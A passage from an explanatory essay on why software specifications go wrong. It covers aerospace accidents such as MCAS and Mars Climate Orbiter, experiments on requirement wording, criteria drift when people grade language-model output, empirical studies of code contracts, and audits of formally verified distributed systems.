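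Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the rules did not require a second sensor for that rating. The rating depended on the environment assumptions that pilots would notice the movement, pull the nose back up, adjust the stabiliser and, if the problem continued, switch off the motor that drives it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined these assumptions in September 2019. In the simulator sessions that supported them, Boeing had moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. On a real flight, a false reading from that sensor also shakes the pilot's control column to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude alerts. The Lion Air crew had to find the cause while dealing with these warnings. Their sensor was miscalibrated by about 21 degrees,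 and Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual.

The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser motor, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. The assumption about pilots was therefore true of some crews in some circumstances, but Boeing's safety assessment depended on it being true more generally.

MCAS did what its specification required on both flights, so testing the code against that specification would not have found a fault. The flawed assumptions were one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including sensor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency.

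### Mars Climate Orbiter, where the specification was right

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks before the Polar Lander. The orbiter had a correct written specification, although the cause is often described as a confusion of units, which may sound like a gap in the requirements.

During the nine-month flight, a program on the ground calculated the effect of small thruster firings and wrote the results to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required the results in newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program wrote them in pound-force seconds. Since one pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The orbiter approached Mars at a height of about 57 kilometres instead of about 226, far too low to survive.

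NASA's investigation board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause. It also criticised the inadequate end-to-end testing of the ground software and the informal way navigators had raised their doubts about the numbers. Comparing the file with its specification would have exposed the mistake, but that kind of check would not have prevented the Polar Lander, Ariane 5 or 737 MAX failures.

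Mariner 1, which NASA lost at launch in 1962, had the reverse problem. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*, the equations the programmer worked from lacked a bar over one variable to indicate an average. He coded them as written, and the omission became critical when one of the rocket's two radar systems failed.

### Do most software accidents come from requirements?

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks cases like Ariane 5 are typical. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), The Morning Paper's summary of her paper on the subject, the software in almost all software-related aerospace accidents behaved as its designers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole.

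Not every accident Leveson studied came from flawed requirements. In April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had typed a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Leveson also found that several official reports implicated the software but never investigated how the developers had produced it, so assigning those accidents to a phase of development is partly guesswork.

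The most cited count comes from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government's regulator for workplace safety. In *Out of Control*, a 1995 book on why control systems fail, the HSE assigned each of 34 incidents to the phase that contained its primary cause:

| Phase | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
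| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% |

The tutorial *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* presents the 44% as evidence that poor requirements cause most accidents. That figure is the largest share in the table but not a majority, and it represents only 15 incidents. The HSE counted failures of industrial control systems of all kinds, including those with little or no software.

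Hindsight is a serious problem for all these figures, because after an accident it is easy to write a requirement that would have prevented it. NASA training slides (2022) state that many errors can be discussed as "missing" requirements. If every accident counts as a missing requirement, Leveson's claim is true by definition and does not explain the accidents.

A fairer test is whether somebody on the project knew the missing fact beforehand. In all three accidents, somebody did. The Polar Lander's engineers knew about the false signal and had written a rule to deal with it. The Ariane team knew the new trajectory. At Boeing, an engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and a test pilot had earlier taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator. A congressional committee published both facts in 2020. By contrast,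 when debris blinded one of JPL's spacecraft, probably nobody on the project had known beforehand that it could.

Even this test is too easy to pass. Engineers on a large project raise thousands of concerns, and investigators who know the outcome can search for the one that mattered. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* quotes a different explanation from the NASA engineer Michael Holloway, that accidents almost always result from wrong estimates of how likely something is. This fits Ariane 5 and MCAS quite well, since engineers had considered an overflow in the first case and a faulty sensor in the second, and judged the risk acceptable. It doesn't fit the Polar Lander, where a rule wasn't carried over from one document to another. More complete documents might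 have saved the lander, but Boeing had written its assumptions down and needed better evidence for them.

The other difficulty is selection. An error causes an accident only if it gets past every review and test, and tests are much better at finding code that departs from its specification than at finding a bad specification. Suppose a project makes 80 coding errors and 20 requirements errors. If testing removes 95% of the coding errors and half of the requirements errors, four coding errors and ten requirements errors remain. Requirements errors then make up 71% of the remaining errors, although they were 20% of the original ones. They could therefore cause a large share of accidents even if people write requirements no worse than they write code.

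Evidence from development avoids this problem. Testing uncovered Lutz's 209 safety-related errors, and requirements were still their main source. In an article published by NASA (2013), a team that traced 130 root causes of problems in spacecraft development reported that most came from an inadequate understanding of requirements, designs or interfaces, not coding errors. This category is much broader than wrong or missing requirements, and includes cases where somebody misread a sound specification.

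Lutz and Mikulski's flight data count against the strong form of the claim. Those anomalies had also escaped testing, yet engineers resolved 15 of the 44 in flight software by changing only the code, and 11 by adding a requirement. Lutz and Mikulski suggested that JPL's testing was good at removing requirements defects before launch. A September 2023 NASA bulletin on software errors in past aerospace incidents attributed 40% to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. Prokop (2024), in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, warns that the root cause of the incidents in this collection, which include the 737 MAX, may not lie entirely in software.

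The counts based on a defined set of incidents thus put the share at about 25% to 45%, depending on the definition of a requirements error. That is well below "almost all" but above the 15% that Perry and Stieg's respondents traced to the requirements phase. None of the studies counted missing requirements that did no harm, so they cannot show how often a gap in a specification leads to an accident.

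## Why do people leave out or misstate what they want?

Missing requirements come up more often than garbled ones in both the AT&T questionnaires and JPL's flight reports, but neither source explains much about why people leave requirements out. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, gave seven reasons why no project derives its software from a complete statement of requirements. The first is that customers "do not know exactly what they want" and cannot tell developers everything they do know. Good questions may bring out what a customer knows, but not a preference the customer has yet to form. The list also includes facts that emerge only during the work, more detail than anyone can hold in mind, changes from outside, and ordinary human error.

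### Knowledge too familiar to state

People often leave out what they know best, because it doesn't occur to them that others might not know it. The psychologist Elizabeth Newton measured this effect in her 1990 Stanford dissertation. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs for a listener to name. The tappers predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs, but they named only 3 of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and did not allow for how little the tapping conveyed.

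Something similar may have happened on the Mars Polar Lander. Colleagues who had seen the leg sensors give false signals in tests may have thought the reason for the 12-metre rule was too obvious to write down.

Parnas and Clements thought users should ideally write the requirements document, but found that few are equipped to. They recommended that developers draft it and have users review it. This helps because users can object to a wrong sentence more easily than they can think of a missing one. But a reviewer who finds a fact obvious may not notice that the draft omits it.

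### Words that two people read differently

During testing of the Mars rovers, a tester reset a counter and thought he had found a fault when the value the software reported did not change. He had reasonably assumed that the software reported the counter's current value. Lutz and Mikulski explain that it reported the highest value the counter had reached, because the fault-protection software needed the worst case.

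Writing guides for requirements try to prevent such misunderstandings with rules about wording. A common one is to avoid the passive voice, because it can hide who does something. A programmer who reads "if the settings are changed" can't tell whether only an administrator or any user may change them. Henning Femmer and two colleagues tested the rule in 2014. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed their data.

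In Femmer's study, 15 students each read seven one-sentence requirements and drew a diagram of each, showing the people and things it mentioned and the links between them. Seven students read the requirements in the active voice and eight in the passive. Across all seven diagrams, students in the active group missed an average of 4.14 links and those in the passive group missed 7.88, a statistically significant difference. The passive group also missed more people (1.00 against 0.43) and more things (2.00 against 1.29), but those differences could easily be due to chance.

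Frattini and colleagues objected that the original analysis ignored differences in skill between the students. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for these differences, for some sentences being harder than others, and for the fact that a student who leaves out a person can't draw that person's links. The passive voice still seemed to increase the number of missing links slightly, but the estimate was so uncertain that the passive voice might have had no effect or even reduced them.

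The reanalysis may undervalue the rule against the passive voice. If the passive voice hides people, and missing people then cause missing links, a model that holds the number of missing people fixed leaves part of the harm out of its estimate. Fifteen students are too few to settle the question.

In 2015, Jennifer Krisch and Frank Houdek asked experts in the car industry to judge passive sentences from requirements documents. The experts considered most of them harmless because the surrounding text supplied what the sentences left out. Femmer's students had no surrounding text, so his experiment probably exaggerates the harm in a full document. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024), which reviews three studies of the question, finds that passive voice has a slight negative effect on the completeness of the diagrams.

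Other kinds of ambiguity may do more harm. *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, a later paper from Frattini's group, reports an experiment with 25 participants from industry and universities. The passive voice again made little difference, but ambiguous pronouns led participants to draw wrong links. One such pronoun is the "it" in "The system sends the report to the archive and then deletes it."

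Most rules of this kind lack such evidence. An earlier survey cited by Frattini and colleagues examined 57 studies that proposed quality rules for requirements. Only 40 discussed the harm caused by breaking the rules, and only 11 offered any evidence of it. The experiments so far suggest that readers can understand much badly worded text correctly, provided they know the subject and have the rest of the document.

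### People who want incompatible things

Sometimes nobody can write down what "the customer" wants because the people involved want different things. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about public policy in their 1973 paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. In mathematics or chess, they argued, anybody who knows the rules can check a solution. A plan for a new motorway can only be better or worse, and people will disagree about which, depending on whether they would drive on it or live next to it. Rittel and Webber called such planning problems "wicked".

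One example from software is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of the white ones. Its seller replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly right. Researchers then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both mean the same chance of reoffending for each group and have the same error rates for each.

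Everyone could have agreed to a requirement that the scores be fair. The disagreement appears only when somebody has to define "fair" precisely enough to test, because any such definition rules out something that one of the parties wants.

### Wants that form on seeing a result

Rittel and Webber also argued that people can't fully describe a wicked problem before they have thought about solutions, because the description largely determines the remedy. In their example, the solution to poverty involves education if the cause is a lack of skills, and investment if the cause is a weak regional economy.

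Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, found the same in much more ordinary work. They argued against the advice to finish the specification before starting the program. In one of their examples, a programmer building the search command for a text editor reuses an existing pattern-matching routine, which can also handle wild cards (symbols that stand for any text). Nobody had asked for wild cards, but now that they are available, the specification may as well include them.

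The technology can also force a change to the specification. A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed, and in principle it can grow forever. If the programmer stores it in a fixed-size block of memory, the specification has to include a maximum depth. Unlike the first example, which adds something people turn out to want, this change makes them give something up. Whoever wrote the original specification could not have foreseen either change without knowing how the programmer would build the system.

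Martin Feather, who worked in the same group, described its attempt to reduce this problem with Gist, a formal language designed to resemble ordinary speech. It was meant to let an author directly state a rule like "never send the same person more than one copy of a message". But Feather (1984) wrote in *Specification and Transformation* that trying to implement a Gist specification could still suggest changes to it. He thought the gap between an intention and its formal statement could be narrowed but never closed.

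Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw people's criteria change as they graded a language model's output. The researchers gave nine practitioners, who all had experience building products on language models, a prompt that asked a model to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or places, from each of 100 tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic checks for the results. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, turned each one into several candidate checks, and kept the checks that agreed best with the participant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

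As they graded, participants added criteria and changed what existing ones meant, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Several wanted to go back and change their earlier grades. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of their criteria by grading. One participant who had graded first said he had found rules that were not in the prompt. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. At the end, participants rated how well the checks matched their grades, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

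The study was small, and the researchers chose the task. Six of the nine participants did not change the prompt they were given, so they had no purpose of their own to compare the outputs with. People may drift less when they have wanted a particular thing for months.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria of experts in a field, lay users and language models. Some themes in the experts' and lay users' criteria became less common once the two groups were reviewing outputs, perhaps because the examples made certain criteria seem more relevant. The models also tended to fit their criteria to the outputs they saw. Someone who revises her criteria after reading 20 answers may have discovered what she wants, or she may have described the faults of those 20 answers. To tell which, she would have to try the new criteria on answers she hasn't seen.

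In the research behind *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking feedback that language models write for students, programming instructors based their criteria on individual examples. They had no way to verify that a criterion would work for other examples, so they hesitated to apply it to a whole class.

### A world that changes once the program is in it

Even a specification that captures exactly what people want can become wrong later. Meir Lehman of Imperial College London explained this by dividing programs into three classes according to how they relate to the world. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) reproduces the definitions.

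A formal specification completely defines what an S-type program must do. Examples are the sorting program and a program that finds the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers. Such a program is correct if it meets its specification, and no later event can make it incorrect.

For a P-type program, people can state the problem precisely, but the solution has to be an approximation. The rules of chess are exact, yet no computer can examine every possible game, so a chess program estimates which positions are good. Users judge the program by how well it plays, so they may be dissatisfied even if it does exactly what its designers specified. The designers then change how it estimates positions.

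An E-type program mechanises a human activity and becomes part of the world it serves. The designers of a navigation app, for example, can reasonably specify that it should send each driver along the fastest route. But once thousands of drivers use the app, its advice changes the traffic, and commuters fill streets that used to be quiet. Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to outside drivers at rush hour in January 2018 for this reason. Its residents had an interest in the app's requirements whether or not they used it, but this became apparent only after the app had changed their streets.

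*Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) reports that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance. Lehman thought that maintenance of programs embedded in the world never ends, because using them creates new demands. The 70% also includes spending on fixing ordinary bugs, so only part of it comes from new demands.

### Would more care prevent these errors?

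A rival explanation is that most specification errors come from carelessness, and that a more disciplined process would remove them. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist and a pioneer of program proofs, considered the step from requirements to specification the most crucial in a project. He argued that the best software architects should review every part of the specification, and that finding a single error at this stage would justify all the effort (Hoare, 1996).

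Swain (2013) recommends a more mechanical method called enumeration. Engineers list every kind of input the system can receive, work through the possible sequences of inputs, and write down the correct response to each. For the zoo's turnstile, somebody would have to decide what happens if a visitor inserts two coins in a row. Experts in the field then review the answers.

There is evidence that careful checking helps. Gist specifications were hard to read, so Swartout built a tool that paraphrased them in English. Feather reports that it helped even experienced Gist users find errors. These users probably knew what they wanted but hadn't noticed that their formulas meant something else. A careful comparison of the Polar Lander's two requirements documents could also have caught the dropped rule.

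But enumeration covers only the inputs on the list, so it would miss the turnstile's worn damper unless somebody had already thought of it. A practitioner also cannot reconcile the two definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute, or know what she will think of outputs she hasn't seen, however careful she is.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a better process. If it includes building a rough version and showing it to users, it can uncover wants that nobody had yet formed. But such a process prevents errors by supplying information that people lacked. Parnas and Clements accepted that nobody can follow the ideal process, but still advised following it as closely as possible. They wanted the requirements document to mark where information was missing and to describe what the system should do when something goes wrong, which most such documents left to the programmer. A section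 on what to do when something goes wrong might have prompted JPL's engineers to ask about some of the rare events that later caused trouble in flight, even if it couldn't have supplied the answers.

It is unclear how many specification errors are careless, because Walia and Carver did not count the errors in each of their classes, and Perry and Stieg did not ask whether a more careful author would have avoided each fault.

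Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that the choice of method might matter less than people think. Some successful projects wrote a specification before the program, while others built a prototype first. In both cases, the final implementation was the second time somebody had thought carefully about the whole problem, and Berry and Wing proposed that this was the main reason the projects succeeded.

If so, programmers who let a language model write the code lose one of those passes. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 blog post, makes the related point that developers who write code themselves form a specification in their heads as they go. Neither claim comes with measurements.

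## What do programmers actually write in contracts and assertions?

Programmers who keep most of a specification in their heads sometimes write part of it into the code as contracts or assertions, which are single conditions that the computer checks when the program reaches a particular line. Researchers can study these conditions in public code. Most check very little, often only that a piece of data exists.

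### A null check and a full postcondition

*What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from EiffelBase, the standard library of Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts. One EiffelBase method (a named piece of code that other code can call) inserts one list into another, just after a position marked by a cursor. If the list is b, a, r, t and the cursor is on the r, inserting o, n, e gives b, a, r, o, n, e, t.

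The library's programmers wrote a precondition that the inserted list must not be null (the value that stands for a missing object). This catches callers that pass null but does not describe what the method should achieve. Their postcondition required the resulting list to be as long as the two original lists combined and the cursor not to move. That is more than many programmers write, but it doesn't specify where the new items go.

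The method contained a bug that this contract could not reveal. With the cursor before the first letter, inserting "un" into "fold" should give "unfold", but the method produced "funold".

| Condition | Does "funold" satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The inserted list is not null | Yes |
| The new length is 4 + 2 = 6, and the cursor has not moved | Yes |
| The result is the old items up to the cursor, then the inserted items, then the remaining old items | No |

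### What 21 projects contained

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) followed contracts through the histories of 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java. In 14 of the projects, at least 35% of the public methods typically had a precondition, a postcondition or both. In three, 15% or fewer did. The use of invariants varied more. In nine projects, at least a third of the classes (the units that group data with the methods that use it) had an invariant, but in ten, no more than 12% did.

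Programmers wrote preconditions and postconditions about equally often, but the preconditions usually contained more separate conditions. One reason may be that a precondition saves its author work by ruling out inputs the method would otherwise have to handle, while a postcondition adds requirements the method must meet.

Contracts contained null checks far more often than any other kind of condition. Depending on the project, null checks appeared in 36–93% of preconditions in Eiffel, 80–96% in C# and 88–100% in Java. These figures include preconditions that also check other things, so the share that check only for null is lower.

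Estler and colleagues also looked for quantifiers, which fuller specifications often need. A quantifier makes a condition apply to every item in a collection, as in "each item is less than or equal to the next". Programmers practically never used them in preconditions or postconditions, so even the newcomer's specification of sorting, which an empty list satisfies, would have been unusually ambitious in these projects.

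The other feature is the keyword "old", which refers to a value as it was before the method ran. A method that changes a list in place needs something like it to compare the result with the original. C# programmers hardly ever used it. In Java it appeared in at most 3% of a project's postconditions, while in some Eiffel projects the share was as high as 39%. Some methods don't need "old" because they return a new value and leave their input unchanged.

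When programmers changed a method's code, they usually didn't change its contract. Estler and colleagues consider this good practice, because other programmers can rely on a stable contract while the code behind it improves. They add that a contract can't drift far from the code, because the computer checks it during testing and a mismatch soon causes an error. But we would also expect weak conditions to stay the same. "The list is not null" remains correct through almost any rewrite of the method, including one that introduces a bug.

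### Why the studies disagree

Estler and colleagues included only projects in which at least 5% of program elements had contracts. They screened 44 Java projects that officially used a contract notation called JML, and only six had enough contracts and enough recorded revisions. Several of the 21 projects they studied are tools for verifying programs, such as Boogie and Dafny, so their developers were probably unusually keen on specifications. Ten student projects showed several of the same trends on a smaller scale, but those students were taking a course that used Eiffel.

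Studies that did not choose projects for their use of contracts found far fewer contracts. Jens Dietrich and colleagues examined 176 popular Java projects, mainly libraries, and concluded that most made no significant use of contracts. Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira (2024), in *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications*, analysed 2,390 open-source apps written in Java or Kotlin. They counted 248 constructs as contracts, including labels that programmers attach to methods and data. Even so, the median app had only six contracts in its latest version, and the median number of methods was 356. One app, however, had 5,957 of these labels alone.

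| Study | Projects | How the researchers chose them | Amount of contracts | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estler and colleagues | 21 in Eiffel, C# and Java | Already used contracts | On at least 35% of methods in two-thirds of projects | Null checks |
| Schiller and colleagues | C# | Already used Microsoft's Code Contracts | Varied between projects | Null checks |
| Dietrich and colleagues | 176 in Java | Popular | Little in most projects | Preconditions |
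| Ferreira and colleagues | 2,390 Android apps | Active apps from one open-source store | Median of six per app | Java: null checks; Kotlin: other labels |

In Kotlin, ordinary variables cannot be null unless the programmer allows it, so the compiler does most of the null checking. Kotlin code might therefore show what programmers write when they don't need null checks. Only about 3% of the preconditions in Kotlin apps concerned null, compared with at least 78% in Java. Ferreira and colleagues also report that postconditions were the most common type of contract in Kotlin, which might suggest that its programmers describe results more often.

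The labels behind that count don't support this reading. The researchers classed any label attached to a method as a postcondition. More than half of the Kotlin postconditions in the latest versions (3,952 of 7,575) were one of two labels, neither of which describes what the method delivers. One suppresses a warning from a code-checking tool, and the other marks a method that was made more widely accessible only so that tests can call it. In Java, about a fifth of the preconditions were a label meaning that null is allowed, which places no condition on the caller.

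The data from the Android apps also seem to contradict the finding that contracts are stable. Only about 35% of the contracts the researchers tracked stayed the same between the oldest and latest versions they compared, and the most common change was a stronger precondition. But those versions can be years apart, while Estler and colleagues compared each revision with the next. Adding a "not null" label to an unlabelled input also counts as strengthening, although the code may have required a non-null input all along.

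The studies therefore differ much more on how many contracts programmers write than on what the contracts contain. Apart from a few enthusiasts, programmers mostly write easy-to-write, partial conditions on the data going into a method. They rarely specify in full what the method should do.

### Do assertions reduce defects?

Conditions that are easy to write may still be worth writing. Kudrjavets and colleagues studied two Microsoft components and found fewer faults where the code had more assertions. Casalnuovo and colleagues found something similar in C and C++ projects on GitHub, though almost all of the benefit came with the first assertion in a file.

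Counsell, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code*, looked for the same effect in two Java telecoms systems. In one, 8.7% of methods with assertions were defective, as were 8.7% of methods without. In the other, 13.8% of methods with assertions were defective, compared with 11.2% of methods without.

Counsell and colleagues studied the code that tests the product, so their results do not refute the earlier ones. An assertion in the product applies to any input, but one in a test usually covers only that test's inputs. A defect in a test method is also a fault in the test, not in the product. The company also said many of its problems arose at the interfaces with suppliers' systems rather than in low-level code.

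The earlier results are hard to interpret too, because better programmers may write more assertions. Kochhar and Lo studied 185 Java projects and found that developers with more experience, and with more responsibility for the code, used assertions more often. Their code might have had fewer defects even without the assertions.

### What stronger contracts found

Polikarpova and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the code the same and changing only the contracts. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, which programmers had used for over 20 years, and replaced the postconditions and invariants with nearly complete ones. An automatic tool called the methods in both versions with random inputs and reported every broken contract. It ran about 87 million test cases, split almost evenly between the versions.

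The original contracts revealed 48 real faults in the code. The strong ones revealed 103, including 62 that the original contracts had missed. The researchers reported all 110 distinct faults to the library's developers, who confirmed 107 as bugs to fix. The tool also exposed 15 original contracts that were wrong.

Some of the missed faults were in basic behaviour. For example, the library treated two sets with the same elements in a different order as different. The original postcondition for comparing sets required only that equal sets have the same size and that the comparison give the same answer in either direction. Conditions that the researchers' tool generated automatically exposed another 11 faults. Most of these conditions specified what a method must leave unchanged. Programmers seldom write them because the list of things a method should not change is long and tedious.

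The work took one person about five weeks. It raised the amount of specification from 20 to 46 words and symbols for every 100 of code, and two-thirds of the increase was in postconditions. Polikarpova and colleagues calculated that it found about four defects per working day, including faults that the original contracts also found. Counting only the 62 faults that the original contracts missed gives a little over two per day, which still seems worthwhile for a widely used library.

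The effort may be less worthwhile for other software. Programmers largely agree on what a list or a set should do, and each has an exact mathematical counterpart. A billing system or a news app has neither advantage, and its programmers may not know what the customer wants. Experts who had developed the method also wrote the strong contracts. In a smaller trial, a bachelor's student spent about 58 hours learning the method and applying it to nine C# classes, and the tests then found nine faults. The library's developers did not assess those faults.

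Strengthening a contract can also hide faults. The researchers tightened 12 preconditions in the classes for tree structures to rule out circular links. The tool then stopped reporting four faults it had found with the original contracts, because it no longer tried the inputs that triggered them. The code was still wrong for those inputs, but the contract now made the caller responsible for avoiding them.

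Five weeks is also a modest effort compared with formal proof, which needs 1.5 to 9 elements of specification per element of code, according to the studies the researchers cite.

### Rules that are too strong

Contracts that programmers write for their own methods tend to be too weak, while the general rules that researchers write for other people's code are often too strong. *How Good Are the Specs?*, by Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, tested rules for using the standard Java library. Other researchers had written 182 of them by hand from statements in the library's documentation about what programmers must or should do. The monitoring tool JavaMOP checked the rules while the tests of 200 open-source projects ran, and reported every violation.

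Legunsen and colleagues inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules. They judged 530 to be false alarms and 110 to be true bugs, and could not classify 12. False alarms therefore made up 82.81% of the 640 they could classify. Another 17 rules, which a program had inferred from recordings of running code, did worse, with 186 false alarms and 4 true bugs among 200 violations.

Several violations sometimes came from the same bug. After removing duplicates and two bugs that developers had already fixed, the researchers reported 95 bugs across both kinds of rule. By the time of publication, developers had fixed 74 and rejected three reports.

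Only 11 of the 182 hand-written rules led to a bug, and half of the 110 true bugs came from a single rule about output that a program had not finished writing. The figure of 110 may be too high, because developers sometimes accepted fixes out of politeness or caution. One said he was not convinced a change was necessary but that it would do no harm. The false alarm rate may also be too low, because the researchers had already set aside 21 rules that accounted for over 4,700 other violations. Two of those rules reported a violation on every use of certain methods.

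The rule that researchers use most often as an example concerns iterators, which are objects that hand out the items of a collection one at a time. It requires a program to ask the iterator whether another item exists before requesting it. The rule is too strong because there are other correct ways to make sure that an item exists. For example, a program that has just checked that a list isn't empty can safely request the first item without asking. The rule produced 150 false alarms and 4 true bugs.

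Another rule forbids any change to a map, which stores values under keys, while a program is looping over it. Adding a key at that point can cause an error, but replacing the value of an existing key is harmless. All nine violations the researchers inspected were false alarms.

The false alarm rate can be high even when most of the rules are sensible. The projects were popular and passed all their tests, so developers had probably fixed many of the real bugs already, and false alarms make up a larger share of the violations when few bugs remain. But 119 of the hand-written rules were never broken, and most of those that were broken revealed no bugs.

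The researchers asked other JavaMOP developers why anyone would use the rule about maps. The developers replied that a user can either put more effort into a precise rule or write a simple one and discard the false alarms by hand. Legunsen and colleagues estimated that they spent over 1,200 hours inspecting the violations and preparing bug reports. If such rules served as a checker in training, nobody would discard the false alarms, and each one would be a false reject.

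## How often are the specifications of formally verified systems wrong?

Most contracts that programmers write specify little, and not much depends on them. In formal verification, engineers write the specification in logic and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it, so a great deal depends on the specification being right. These engineers are usually experts who know that a mistake in it would undermine the proof. Even so, researchers who audited such specifications found errors in nearly every system they examined, though few of those errors had caused a failure.

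### What a proof depends on

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, divide the conditions a proof's guarantee depends on into three groups. The specification has to be right, the verification tools have to work, and so does everything the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. Engineers call all of this the trusted computing base, because the proof assumes it is correct.

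Audits can find specification errors in software that works. Fonseca and colleagues point out that verified code can misbehave only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or the tools hides that mistake.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca and colleagues audited IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that store copies of the same data on several computers. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent when a machine crashes or messages arrive late. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

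| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proof tool crashed, IronFleet's build program reported that the code had passed |
| Unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data |
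| The proved protocols | 0 | |

A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server can receive the same request twice. IronFleet's code recognised duplicates, but its specification did not require this, so the proof still passed when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check. IronFleet's developers disagreed that the omission was an error. They said they knew about it, their definition of correct behaviour did not cover duplicates, and the application running on the servers could remove them. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as an error because most applications expect the servers to remove duplicates.

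The other specification error was in an example program that came with Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and anyone who can see the message should also see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo existed whenever the message did. Instead it checked again that the message existed, so the check could never fail.

The 11 bugs in the connecting code are harder to classify. In each case, the proved code relied on a false assumption about this layer. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume that the network never loses or duplicates a message, but its servers sent messages in a way that allows both. A server could therefore apply an old update a second time and overwrite newer data. In Jackson's terms, K was false. Counting such environment assumptions as part of the specification raises the number of specification errors from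 2 to 13.

Fonseca and colleagues spent over eight months on the audit and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so finding none is impressive. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, only about 2% of the 555 bugs sampled. Most of the others were in parts such as storage and management tools, which the three verified systems either lacked or did not cover in their proofs.

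### Ten errors in six systems

Fonseca and colleagues relied mainly on reading and manual testing. Goldweber and colleagues built IronSpec partly to reduce that labour. It works on specifications in Dafny and combines three techniques.

The simplest is an automatic check of which inputs and outputs the specification mentions. It gives its strongest warning if no postcondition depends on the input, as in the sorting specification that an empty output list satisfies, or if no postcondition restricts the output. It gives a milder warning if the postconditions restrict only part of the output. These warnings led the researchers to five errors.

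Two of the five were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The postconditions of its two main methods, Encrypt and Decrypt, restricted only some of the many parts of their results. The smaller methods inside them had their own conditions, but the main methods' specifications did not include these. An Encrypt method that ignored the message and always returned a single zero byte would have passed verification.

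IronSpec also lets testers write small proofs about concrete cases. A tester might claim that a sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the output for [42, 1, 500]. If the proof tool can't confirm this, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts the output. That second proof succeeds for the newcomer's specification, which shows that it accepts an output with a number missing.

Such proofs uncovered three errors in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain network agree on the next block of transactions even if some of them are malicious. The specification includes a model of what a malicious computer can do, and the model was wrong in two ways:

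- It was too restrictive about copying. A malicious computer could not take signatures from a proposal for a new block and put them into an announcement that the block was final. A real attacker could copy anything it received.
- It was too generous about forgery. A malicious computer could put honest computers' signatures into a proposal without having received them, which the cryptography is supposed to prevent.

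The third error, related to the forgery problem, was a loose specification of the function that creates a new block. It allowed even an honest computer to send a proposal that already carried a full set of signatures.

The proof passed because the errors cancelled out. Forged signatures in a proposal did no harm because another error stopped a malicious computer from copying them into a final announcement. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the restriction on copying, the proof failed, and they constructed a sequence of events that violated the protocol's main safety property.

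The remaining technique needs a finished proof. IronSpec makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than". It discards any changed version that is weaker than the original, equivalent to it or vacuous, and then reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, the program meets a stricter specification than the original, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

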